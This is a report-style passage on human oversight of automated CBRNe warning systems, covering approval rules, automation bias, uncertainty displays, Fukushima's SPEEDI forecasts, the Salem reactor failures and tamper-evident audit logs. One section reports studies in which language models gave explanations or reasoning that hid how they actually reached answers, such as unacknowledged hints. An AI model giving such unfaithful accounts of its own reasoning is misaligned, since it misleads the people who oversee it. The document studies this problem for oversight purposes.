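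The method raised average accuracy mainly by accepting the AI's correct answers more often, and the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice and 17 points worse than people alone. If the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody checks further. Tie-breaks were needed in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the data. A laboratory can usually find a second expert for that many samples, but a station at ten past eight cannot. The station operator could record what the camera shows before the name of the chemical appears, which takes a few seconds and requires no extra staff.

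Two-person approval has a mixed record. McGinnis's argument about Hawaii is convincing, yet *Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as single pilots. The two cases are compatible, because the others in Hawaii had understood that it was a drill, whereas two pilots in one cockpit read the same displays. In the worked example, a second approver with the same skill and independent evidence would raise reviewer A's catch rate from 80 to 96 per cent. A second approver fooled by the same misleading data as reviewer B would raise B's catch rate only from 45 to 53 per cent. If either person can block an action, adding a second approver will also nearly double the number of wrong rejections.

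The second person should therefore have a different source of information, such as the camera, a phone line to the platform or the reports that officials hear on BioWatch's conference call. They should also form a view before hearing the first approver's. Requiring two people to sign off from the same screen adds delay and fairly little protection.

The evidence for limiting workload is weaker than one would expect. In the prescribing experiment, wrong software advice misled students at least as much in simple tasks as in complex or interrupted ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes findings on time pressure as inconsistent and perhaps dependent on the task. More time does seem to help when people have very little. In an experiment reported in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), people rejected 48 per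 cent of wrong AI predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25.

The researchers who ran that experiment proposed giving people more time when the AI's confidence is low and less when it is high. This is efficient for routine work but risky for rare hazards, because a mistake made with high confidence would get the shortest review. The findings support a minimum review time for serious actions and regular breaks from monitoring. They do not show how many alarms one operator can handle in a shift.

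Effort affects how well people check recommendations, as does time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a phone call, the interface encourages operators to accept.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps. Immediately after a visible failure, they resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but an error seems to make people alert only briefly, so a monthly drill with planted errors would probably do little to keep them attentive between drills.

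Planted errors are more useful for measuring the catch rate. If operators catch 40 of 50, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 67 and 89 per cent. Operators' own opinions of how well they check are no substitute for this measurement, since people in the same study often felt confident after missing a defect. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that a better display helped reviewers find errors faster and raised their confidence, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

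Errors planted to test operators must never reach the public. After the 2018 false missile alert in Hawaii, the FCC recommended separating test software from live software and practising in a closed environment. Supervisors should also explain the purpose of drills, because operators who learn only that the system makes mistakes may start to reject correct warnings. In *Check the box!*, participants who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group, which offers some support for training.

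Authority to refuse is hard to test in an experiment, but there is some evidence for its components. In another flight simulation that *Check the box!* describes, people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of decisions. People can hardly bear that responsibility without the power to refuse. An operator who refuses a recommendation also needs another option. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool in a power grid control room that shows evidence for and against several options, so the operator compares alternatives instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. The paper gives no error rates for the tool, so the idea is promising but unproven. Operators with authority to refuse can also reject good advice,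 as the Vincennes case shows.

A prepared cancellation message has the most direct evidence behind it, though the evidence comes from one incident. Hawaii's officials had confirmed with Pacific Command by 8:10 that there was no missile, so with a message ready they could have corrected the alert about 30 minutes earlier. The correction has to go out over the same channels as the alert, as McGinnis recommended, and staff must know they can send it without outside permission. It also needs its own quick check, because a mistaken "all clear" during a real release could send people back into the vapour.

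Correcting false alarms quickly also lowers the probability of a real hazard needed to justify acting. In the earlier district evacuation example, a false alarm caused a loss of 30 units and a timely evacuation saved 20, so evacuation was justified only if the probability of a real hazard exceeded 60 per cent. If a prompt correction turned people back early and halved the loss from a false alarm, the threshold would fall to about 43 per cent. Officials could then warn people sooner in a real emergency.

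### Review as a source of responsibility

Defenders of human approval can accept all these figures and still want a person to decide, because their argument doesn't depend on the person being more accurate than the software. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable. People who have to leave their homes may also reasonably expect an official to explain why and answer for the decision. The argument is strongest for decisions that weigh one group's safety against another's, because accuracy alone cannot settle them.

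Accountability depends on the official having made a decision. If an operator has eight seconds, sees only the machine's conclusion and has never refused a recommendation, their approval doesn't show the public whether anyone weighed the evacuation. It may even weaken accountability by directing blame at the operator and away from the people who bought, configured and staffed the system. Hawaii's false missile alert shows how easily this can happen. Oliveira attributed the alert and the delay in correcting it to insufficient management controls, poor software design and human factors, and noted that colleagues had raised concerns about the employee for more than ten years. The agency dismissed the employee, and its administrator was later replaced.

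To check a machine's recommendation properly, an approver needs enough time to examine the case, at least one source of evidence that the machine did not use, and the training to interpret that evidence. They also need the authority to refuse, and protection from punishment when a reasonable decision turns out to be wrong. Their employer should use planted errors to measure how many mistakes they catch and how much good advice they reject. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone does not meet these conditions.

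When there is too little time for a real review, as with the station's air ducts, responsibility has to rest with the people who approved the machine's rules.

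## What a system must explain about its output

The person who approves a protective action needs enough information to disagree with the system's output. At the railway station, this person is first the operator and later an incident commander from the fire service. The commander decides whether to clear the concourse, what protective equipment the crews should wear and which antidote the ambulances should bring. FEMA's *Planning and Decision Framework for Chemical Incident Consequence Management* (2022) covers the slower decisions that follow, in which commanders from several agencies weigh many local factors as they assess contamination, clean a site and let people back in.

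The commander mainly wants to know whether the classifier's answer is reliable enough to act on, while an engineer repairing the classifier may want to know what happened inside the network. Five items cover most of what the commander wants to know.

| Item | Example for the station's alarm |
|---|---|
| Evidence used | Two detectors and one laser measurement, all since 8:08 |
| Evidence missing | No reading from the lower platforms, where the detector is offline |
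| Rival hypotheses | A toxic industrial chemical, or a cleaning solvent with a similar spectrum |
| Confidence | In trials at this station, answers with this score were right about seven times in ten |
| What would change the advice | A second measurement that matches the solvent, with nobody ill on camera |

The system should list rival hypotheses separately if they call for different actions. Two nerve agents that need the same antidote and the same safety distance can share a line on the screen, but a harmless solvent that could explain the same reading needs its own. The system should also state what evidence would change its conclusion, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation, so that the commander knows what to find out next.

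### Naming a substance

Most chemical identification compares a measured spectrum with a library, so the simplest explanation is a list of the closest matches. If the best match has a similarity of 0.94 and the second has 0.93, a screen that shows only the best match hides a near tie. An overlay of the measured and library curves, like the one Mathews and colleagues plotted, also shows features the match doesn't explain, such as a peak that may come from a second substance. Most commanders can't read such a plot, so they need a chemist on the phone or a summary in words.

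Feature attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One method is to blank out a band of the spectrum and run the classifier again. If the score for the toxic chemical falls from 0.91 to 0.30, the classifier relied heavily on that band, and a chemist who knows that a common solvent also absorbs there has reason to doubt the result. The method can mislead when two bands carry the same information, because blanking either one alone barely changes the score.

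Some attribution methods reveal little about what an image classifier has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned values in image classifiers with random ones, and several methods still produced almost the same picture of the "important" areas.

Accurate confidence scores are hard to produce. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of its answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. But this holds only for the mix of cases used to check it. Suppose half the test samples were toxic and the classifier now gives the station's vapour a score of 0.99. With an even mix, that score means the spectrum is 99 times as likely to come from a toxic sample as from a harmless one. The station has 240 false alarms for every real one, so the odds of a real release are 99 to 240, a probability of about 29 per cent. The commander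 should see that probability, or at least a warning that the 0.99 is valid only for an even mix.

### Lists with a known error rate

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a list that contains the true answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90 per cent. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces the method to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s and describes it as a way to add a measure of uncertainty to an existing model.

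In an invented example, a laboratory runs 19 known samples, none of them used in training, through the classifier. Each sample's error score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct chemical. Staff sort the scores and use the 18th smallest for a 90 per cent list. If that score is 0.85, the system lists every chemical with a probability of at least 0.15. For a 95 per cent list, they use the largest score. If that is, say, 0.93, the system lists every chemical with a probability of at least 0.07.

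| Chemical | Probability for the station's vapour | On the 90% list | On the 95% list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.21 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.09 | No | Yes |
| All others | 0.08 together, none above 0.03 | No | No |

The method works because the vapour's error score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, provided the vapour comes from the same mix as the 19 samples. The chance that it falls among the lowest 18 is therefore 18 in 20, or 90 per cent. A poor classifier keeps the same guarantee but produces longer lists. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) adds that well-designed lists grow when the classifier is less certain, and are shorter on average than fixed-length lists with the same success rate.

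With 19 samples, the highest rate the method can guarantee without listing every chemical is 95 per cent. Guaranteeing 99 per cent takes at least 99 samples. The rate is also an average over all substances, so if one sample in 50 is a nerve agent, the lists could omit it every time and still be right in 98 per cent of cases. Calibrating each chemical separately solves this, but at the 99 per cent rate a library of 100 chemicals would need at least 9,900 measurements, and real measurements of dangerous agents are scarce.

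The vapour also has to resemble the calibration samples. *Raman Spectrum Matching with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) applies conformal prediction to the light that materials scatter from a laser, and assumes that validation and test data follow the same distribution. A dusty platform or a new sensor can break that assumption. Similarly, SAPEA notes that a flood forecasting system that performs well in one river basin may fail in another.

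A novel agent violates the assumption. Its name is not among the candidates, so no list can contain it, and the true success rate for that agent is zero whatever rate the screen shows. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) tested a classifier on spectra of cosmic events, such as unusual stellar explosions, from classes the classifier had never seen. At the 90 per cent setting, 77.5 per cent of these spectra produced a list with one name, which was necessarily wrong. For known classes the share was 89 per cent, so a one-name list is almost no evidence that a substance is familiar.

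A looser setting of 80 per cent gave a better warning, returning an empty list for 40 per cent of the unfamiliar spectra. An empty list suggests that the object matches no known class, but known substances can also produce one at this setting because the method allows one miss in five. The Raman software always keeps the best match so that the list is never empty. That may be convenient in a laboratory, but it would remove a useful alarm from a CBRNe detector.

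The length of a list is a poor substitute for this warning. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) suggests that list length mainly reflects noise in the data rather than gaps in the model's knowledge, though it notes that nobody has formalised the link. A detector therefore needs a separate filter for unfamiliar spectra, like the one in Mathews and colleagues' laser system.

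### Why one plume map is not enough

A plume forecast depends on an estimate of the release and a forecast of the weather. In simplified form:

concentration at a place = release rate × dilution factor

The dilution factor depends on the wind, the turbulence and the terrain. Doubling the release rate doubles every concentration on the map but leaves the direction of the plume unchanged. An error in the wind direction moves the plume. At 10 km from the source, an error of 20 degrees shifts the plume's centre by about 3.5 km, which is enough to place it over the wrong town.

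Forecasters can show this by running the model many times with different plausible inputs. Suppose the vapour passes over the northern district in 13 of 20 runs, the eastern district in five and the river in two. A single map based on the most likely wind would show the eastern district as clean, even though the vapour reaches it in a quarter of the runs. With the costs in the earlier example, evacuating a district ahead of a fast-moving plume was justified when the chance of the plume reaching it was above 10 per cent. Officials using only the single map would therefore leave people in the eastern district when they should move them.

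How reliable the share of runs is depends on the range of inputs. If all 20 runs start from the same wrong guess about when the leak began, their agreement is weak evidence that the forecast is right. The forecast should therefore list which inputs the modellers varied and which they held fixed.

### SPEEDI and the Fukushima accident

When an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan had a system ready to forecast how radioactive material would spread, called SPEEDI (System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information). A second system was supposed to supply SPEEDI with the release rate, using data from the reactors. The equipment that sent those data lost power in the earthquake, and its backup battery was not connected. The battery cable was too short when workers tried to install it in November 2010, and nobody had finished the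 installation. A communications line also failed on the afternoon of the earthquake, so SPEEDI had no release rate.

As a fallback, SPEEDI's operators ran a calculation every hour from 4 p.m. on 11 March to see where a release of one becquerel per hour, a tiny nominal amount, would go. In effect, this gave only the dilution factor. Each run at first forecast only two hours ahead, according to Chino's *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*. Government agencies also ordered dozens of runs with assumed releases. NISA, the nuclear regulator at the time, made 45 of them by 15 March.

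The hourly maps went to NISA, the Nuclear Safety Commission (a government advisory body), the emergency centre near the plant, Fukushima Prefecture and the science ministry in charge of SPEEDI. Some travelled by fax or e-mail because the earthquake had cut the usual links. Only the prefecture's monitoring centre used the maps, to plan where to measure radiation. The other recipients saw that they gave no actual doses and put them aside.

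Soon after 1:30 a.m. on 12 March, NISA prepared a forecast for the Prime Minister's office, with a note that it was unreliable because it was based on an assumed release. Cabinet staff treated the forecast as background information and did not report it to the Prime Minister, Naoto Kan. Ministers drew the evacuation zones as circles of 3, 10 and then 20 km. The government Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* adds that nobody had asked the science ministry's senior officials to attend the discussions about the zones.

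Reporters asked for the forecasts on 15 March, but publication took weeks. On 16 March the science ministry decided that the Nuclear Safety Commission should run SPEEDI. The commission began using SPEEDI, though it did not understand the decision as a transfer of the system. On 23 March it published a dose estimate based on radiation measurements. Its staff had compared the measurements with the radiation that a nominal release would have caused at the same places, and used the ratio to work out the size of the real release. Officials still planned to withhold the runs with assumed releases because they might confuse people. On 25 April the chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, ordered the release of everything, and the agencies had put the results online by 3 May. By then some people had fled to places with higher radiation, according to The Japan Times' *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions*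 (2012).

#### What the inquiries concluded

The Investigation Committee found that the nominal-release maps could have helped people choose when and in which direction to leave. Its clearest example is from 15 March. At 11 a.m., with very high radiation at the plant's gate, the government told people living 20 to 30 km away to stay indoors. Many left anyway, and those who set out from Minamisoma and Namie after about 3 p.m. may have travelled in the same direction as the plume. The committee argued that they could have waited until after 7 a.m. the next day, when SPEEDI showed the plume heading out to sea. The government had already accepted, in a report to the International Atomic Energy Agency quoted in Isotope News (2014), that officials should have used the forecasts as a guide to evacuation and published them from the start.

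Parliament's inquiry, NAIIC, disagreed, concluding that without release data SPEEDI was not accurate or reliable enough to draw evacuation zones. It also found that many people mistook the commission's backward estimate for a forecast the government had held from the beginning.

Chino checked the maps against radiation readings that the prefecture published in September 2012. On 12, 15 and 16 March, the forecasts followed the main plumes with a lag of up to about three hours, but they failed on the calm mornings of 12 and 13 March, when the wind had no definite direction. Chino works for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, whose predecessor developed SPEEDI, but the agency did not produce the readings.

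Both inquiries were partly right, because the size of an evacuation zone depends on the release rate but the direction of danger does not. NAIIC's objection applies to the zones. The committee's argument about direction is strong, but its advice on timing relies partly on hindsight. Its table combines hourly maps that each extended only two hours ahead, so the maps available at 11 a.m. on 15 March could not show the next morning's wind. A separate 24-hour forecast had reached the emergency centre at 2:32 a.m. It correctly predicted contamination to the north-west that evening, which was enough reason to warn people against that route.

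The opportunity on 16 March was also short, because the plume turned inland again around noon. Ministers had estimated that moving the 150,000 people affected by a wider evacuation order would take several days. The forecasts could have helped people who were leaving anyway, but they could not have made a full evacuation safe.

NISA called the whole forecast unreliable in its note, although the main unknown was the amount released. It could have written a better note by giving the likely direction of the release, warning readers not to treat the map as a dose estimate, and citing the radiation readings at the gate as the sign that a release was under way.

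#### How the policy changed

Japan's guidelines, revised in February 2013, moved away from using radiation forecasts to decide evacuations. In a severe accident, people within 5 km of the plant leave at once, while those farther out, up to 30 km, stay indoors until measurements show whether they should leave. Kawada, in *SPEEDI radiation forecasting dropped by NRA as primary alert system*, reports that the same revision reduced SPEEDI, the forecasting system, to "reference information".

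In October 2014 the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, went further and ruled out using SPEEDI results to decide on evacuation. Its *緊急時迅速放射能影響予測ネットワークシステム(SPEEDI)の運用について* (2014) explains that nobody can know in advance when a damaged plant will release radioactive material or how much, and that weather forecasts are always uncertain, so acting on the results could increase people's exposure. In April 2015 the guidelines dropped forecasts like SPEEDI's from protective decisions, though Shiga Prefecture's summary of the changes, *原子力災害対策指針改正のポイント*, notes that they can still be used for planning.

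Relying on measurements also has drawbacks. In 2011, only one of Fukushima's 24 fixed monitoring posts still worked, according to NAIIC. Measurements can also come too late. Iodine tablets may not protect people well if officials wait until they have observed the plume. According to Shiga Prefecture, this is why the revised policy does not count the tablets as a workable measure outside the 30 km zone.

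The Science Council of Japan's *Proposals from Academia for More Resilient Nuclear Disaster Countermeasures* (2023) urged the government to combine forecasts with monitoring. It called the present arrangement "abnormal" because local governments may use forecasts only on their own responsibility. *Sheltering or Evacuation?*, by Yamazawa, Kimura and colleagues, also favours combining the two. According to JAIF, a nuclear industry association, the September 2025 revision of the guidelines still treats preventive evacuation and sheltering indoors as the critical measures.

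The regulator's rule makes the most sense close to a plant, where people should leave regardless of wind direction. Farther out, the wind largely determines who is exposed, so the Science Council has the better argument there, provided officials see the range of possible plumes.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Explanations often make people trust a system more without helping them notice when it is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on judging the tone of reviews and answering law school admission questions. Advice with a confidence score improved their results. Adding an explanation did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. In a CBRNe setting, that would strengthen automation bias.

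*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports an exception. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made the suggested route easy to check. The explanation made little difference in easy mazes because people could easily solve those themselves.

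The two results are consistent if an explanation helps mainly when checking it takes less work than solving the problem. A measured curve drawn over a library curve meets this condition for a chemist, as does a plume map for an officer who can see which way the smoke is blowing. A coloured strip showing which parts of a spectrum influenced a network probably does not meet it for a station operator, who cannot tell whether the strip makes sense.

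Direct evidence supports showing people a list of possible answers. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* reports a randomised trial in which people given conformal lists were more accurate than people given fixed-length lists that were equally likely to contain the correct answer. The participants did not face a toxic vapour or a two-minute deadline, so a station should repeat the comparison with its own operators before relying on the result.

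### Simple models and explanations added afterwards

A designer can avoid part of the problem by choosing a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score. Rudin (2019) argues for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. An explanation added afterwards is a simpler model of the original. It must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original, the simpler model could replace it. Rudin also argues that for data with meaningful, well-defined variables, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones.

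This argument is convincing for the step from evidence to recommendation, where the inputs are few and meaningful, such as the number of detectors in alarm, the named chemical, the wind and the number of people who are ill. A points score over these inputs can be inspected as easily as any fixed rule. The argument is weaker for raw spectra with overlapping signals, where a neural network may find patterns that no short rule captures. A sensible design can use a network to propose the chemical, library curves to let a chemist check it, and readable rules to turn the result into advice.

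However, readable models do not make people good at finding mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 people. In most of the experiments, participants predicted apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them. The engineers and inspectors who examine the rules in advance need all of that detail, but the operator needs only the few items relevant to the decision.

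### Reasons written by language models

When a language model explains why it recommends evacuation, the explanation is another output of the same model. It may be clear and still not describe how the model arrived at the recommendation.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one. The answer was correct, but the explanation was a plausible account of how people add and did not match the pathways the researchers had traced.

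The same gap appears in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the test is still worth running. In a control room, the hint might be a log note that the shift supervisor already suspects an attack. The model could base its answer on that suspicion and then write a justification that cites only the detector readings.

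Written reasoning is more informative when the task is hard. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated this kind of test with hints that a model could use only by working through several steps. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it reported that the written reasoning then almost always revealed that the model had used the hint. Investigators therefore have reason to read such reasoning, especially for long calculations. It is less reliable for a quick judgement such as "evacuate", which a model can reach without writing anything down.

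Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. Wording that matched the model's own confidence helped people judge the accuracy of its answers.

An operator should treat the reason a language model gives for its output as a claim to check. Each statement in it should link to the reading, camera image or rule it relies on, so that the operator can see whether the evidence exists. Testers can also remove the cited evidence and see whether the output changes. If the stated reason for evacuating is the camera image, they delete the image and run the case again several times, since outputs vary by chance. If the model still recommends evacuation as often as it did with the image, the image was probably not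 the deciding factor.

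## What an audit trail must record

On 22 February 1983, the automatic shutdown system of a reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed, and nobody noticed, although the plant's computer had printed a record of the failure. The company restarted the reactor, and the same system failed again on 25 February.

### The failure that nobody noticed

At Salem, the current that holds up the control rods passes through two circuit breakers, and opening either one shuts the reactor down. A small attachment on each breaker opens it in response to an electrical signal from the protection system. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), neither breaker opened automatically on either day, probably because the attachments were worn and poorly lubricated. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times.

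On 22 February, an electrical fault had set off many alarms and disabled some of the control room's indicators. The operators took 20 to 30 seconds to assess the plant and start a manual shutdown. By coincidence, the protection system sent its own signal at almost the same moment. The reactor shut down as expected, so it was easy to overlook that the automatic signal had failed to trigger the shutdown.

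The evidence was on a computer printout that listed events with their times. The company reviewed each shutdown but had no formal procedure for the reviews, and its operations staff were not familiar with interpreting the timing of the entries. They discovered the first failure on 26 February, when questions from NRC inspectors made them look at the printout again. By then they had restarted the reactor once with the faulty breakers, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* points out.

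Even a careful reader could have misunderstood the printout, because in tests after the failures, signals shorter than ten milliseconds produced a shutdown alarm and a printout entry without fully starting the protection system. The NRC distinguishes a "demand" signal, which calls for a shutdown, from a "confirmatory" signal, which shows that the equipment has responded. In the second failure, operators took about 30 minutes to realise that the protection system had failed, and afterwards they couldn't say which of the two signals a red light on their panel meant. An audit trail therefore needs separate entries for the command and the equipment's response.

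### What the NRC required afterwards

Under Salem's new procedure, two senior staff review every reactor shutdown of this kind. They record the state of the plant beforehand, who was on duty, which equipment was out of service and how the event began, and they attach the printout and charts. They also list any expected alarms that did not appear. If they can't establish the cause, a safety committee must examine the event before the general manager may authorise a restart. The NRC still doubted that operations staff understood the printouts well enough, so the company agreed that an instrument specialist would read each one before a restart.

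In July 1983 the NRC sent every US reactor operator Generic Letter 83-28, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983). An ATWS, or "anticipated transient without scram", is a disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down automatically. The letter required operators to report under oath how they would make sure, before restarting after an unplanned shutdown, that they understood its cause and how the safety equipment had responded. It also covered the classification of safety equipment, testing after maintenance and the reliability of the shutdown system.

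The NRC's *Issue 75*, a later summary, describes the technical side of the review as the ability to "record, recall, and display" the data needed for a diagnosis. The NRC put the review procedures, but not the recorders, in its highest priority group. This ranking fit what happened at Salem, where the computer had recorded the failure but the review had missed it.

*Review of Licensee and Applicant Responses to NRC Generic Letter 83-28* (1985), by the NRC contractor SAIC, gives figures for the requirement. A recorder should distinguish events about 100 milliseconds apart. Instruments that follow changing quantities, such as pressure, should take a reading at least every ten seconds and keep readings from five minutes before the shutdown until ten minutes after it. The recorders should cover both the measurements that can trigger a shutdown and the signals that show whether the equipment worked.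 They need a power supply that keeps working during an outage, and the plant has to keep the data readable throughout its life.

When SAIC applied these criteria to the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, the event recorder passed but the instruments for slower changes did not, partly because they kept one group of readings only from about two minutes before a shutdown to three minutes after it. A plant could depart from the figures if it showed that its equipment still allowed an adequate reconstruction.

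SAIC also states that Salem had not kept the printout from 22 February, but the NRC's report describes staff rereading it. The NRC's report is the better evidence on this point because it was written within five weeks of the events.

An audit trail should let someone who was not there reconstruct the sequence of events, whether or not the system involves a reactor. Salem's printout held the necessary data, but almost no one at the plant who had to use it could reconstruct the sequence from it.

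### The record field by field

For an automated CBRNe decision, the record needs at least these fields:

| Field | What to store | What it lets an investigator check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Raw readings, or a reference to a protected file that holds them | Whether the evidence supports the output |
| Calibration | Date and result of the last check, known faults, detectors offline | Whether the air changed or the instrument drifted |
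| Time | When the event happened, when the message arrived, and the clock's last measured error | The order of events |
| Software | Exact versions of the program, model and chemical library | Which system made the decision |
| Settings | Alarm conditions in force, and who last changed them | Whether a changed setting caused the result |
| Output | The full list of candidates with scores, including for dismissed alarms | Near ties and wrong dismissals |
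| Screen | What appeared, when, and whether anything covered it | What the operator could have known |
| Human decision | Who approved, refused or overrode the advice, and why | Who decided, and on what grounds |
| Action | The command, and a separate confirmation from the equipment | Whether the valve or door actually moved |
| Ground truth | Later laboratory and medical findings, or "unknown" | How often the system is right |

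Calibration and maintenance entries need results as well as dates. In January 1983, after an earlier breaker failure, Salem's staff serviced the breakers that failed in February. The work orders wrongly classed the job as unrelated to safety, so the quality department did not review it. An entry that said only "breakers serviced in January" would have been accurate but falsely reassuring, because it would have left out the lack of review.

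Operators have little time to write down reasons during an incident. They can select the main reason from a short on-screen list or record a voice note at the time, then add detail later. The system should store the later detail separately from the original entry, because a reason given after the operator knows the outcome is weaker evidence of what they were thinking.

Ground truth may arrive days after a decision. Staff should add it as a new entry linked to the decision, without changing the original entry. They also need the option to enter "unknown". Otherwise they may record an unexplained alarm as a false one, which makes the system's false alarm rate look higher and its miss rate look lower than the evidence supports.

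### Finding the cause of a delay

This invented log describes a chemical alarm at the railway station on another morning. It leaves out some fields to save space.

| No. | Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 411 | 07:40:50 | Console 2 | Full-screen fault message opens: lower-platform detector offline |
| 412 | 07:41:12 | Detector C4 | Alarm; readings in file 8832; passed calibration three days ago |
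| 413 | 07:41:15 | Rule software 3.2 | Sends command to close air ducts |
| 414 | 07:41:21 | Duct position sensor | Ducts closed |
| 415 | 07:41:40 | Classifier 5.1 | Chemical A 0.71, chemical B 0.18 |
| 416 | 07:41:41 | Rule software 3.2 | Sends advice to clear the concourse to console 2 |
| 417 | 07:45:54 | Console 2 | Operator 17 closes fault message |
| 418 | 07:45:55 | Console 2 | Advice to clear the concourse appears |
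| 419 | 07:46:20 | Console 2 | Operator 17 approves; reason: two people collapsed on camera 6 |
| 420 | 07:46:24 | Loudspeakers | Evacuation announcement starts |
| 433 | Two days later | Laboratory | Air sample contains chemical B |

The announcement started 5 minutes 12 seconds after the detector's alarm. A log without the screen entries would show advice at 07:41:41 and approval at 07:46:20, as if the operator had hesitated for more than four and a half minutes. The full log shows that a message about a broken detector kept the advice off the screen for 4 minutes 14 seconds, and that the operator approved the advice 25 seconds after it appeared.

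The obvious remedy is to stop fault messages from covering emergency advice. The log does not record why the message stayed open for so long. The operator may have been on the phone to the maintenance team about the detector, but an investigator would have to ask to find out.

The laboratory result also shows that the classifier ranked the wrong chemical first, although clearing the concourse was the right response to either chemical. Without that result in the audit trail, the station would probably count this case as a success for the classifier.

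### Clocks, lost connections and full disks

The explanation of the delay depends on the clocks. If console 2's clock had been four minutes fast, the advice would have appeared at 07:41:55 and the operator would have approved it at 07:42:20. The delay would then lie between the approval and the loudspeakers, and the investigator would be examining the wrong equipment. Each device should therefore regularly compare its clock with a common time source and log the difference. If a clock was wrong, staff should add a correction and leave the original times in place.

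Clocks always have some error. If two clocks are each accurate to within 50 milliseconds, their timestamps can't establish the order of events recorded less than 100 milliseconds apart. Message numbers can help by linking the record of a command being sent to the record of it being received, because a device can't receive a command before another device has sent it.

When a detector loses its connection, it should store numbered entries and send them later. The central log needs both the time of each event and the time its message arrived. An alarm raised at 07:41 that arrives at 07:50 is good evidence about the vapour, but the operator could not have used it at 07:45. Detectors should also send a regular message to confirm that they are working, so that a working detector with nothing to report does not look the same as one that has failed.

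Storage limits mainly affect video. If 200 sensors each produce 50 bytes of data a second, they fill less than one gigabyte a day. A hundred cameras at four megabits a second fill more than four terabytes a day. A common solution is to overwrite old video continuously but keep the few minutes before and after each alarm.

This works badly for missed hazards, because without an alarm the system has no trigger to save the video. The storage period should depend on how long people would take to discover a miss. This may be hours for a toxic gas, but patients fall ill days after a biological release. Aviation has had the same problem. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of sound and kept running after the landing, so it recorded over the event.

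### How to make tampering visible

People with access to a log may want to change it after an accident. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changing even one character produces a very different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

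For each new entry, the software joins the previous hash to the text of the entry and calculates the hash of the two together:

new hash = H(previous hash + new entry)

Suppose the hash after entry 417 is 5b20 (real hashes are much longer). The software joins 5b20 to the text of entry 418 and hashes the result to get 9e71. It does the same with 9e71 and entry 419 to get c3d8, then with c3d8 and entry 420 to get 04fa. Every minute, the system sends its latest hash to the fire service's control room, which stores it with the time of arrival.

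Suppose the company that supplied the console wants to hide the display fault and changes the time in entry 418 to 07:41:55. The hash of that entry no longer matches the stored 9e71. The supplier could recalculate this hash and all the later ones to make the station's log look consistent. But the hash after entry 420 would no longer be 04fa, and the fire service has the original. Inserting, deleting or reordering entries causes the same mismatch. Because the fire service receives a hash every minute, an investigator can locate the start of the changes to within about a minute of the log.

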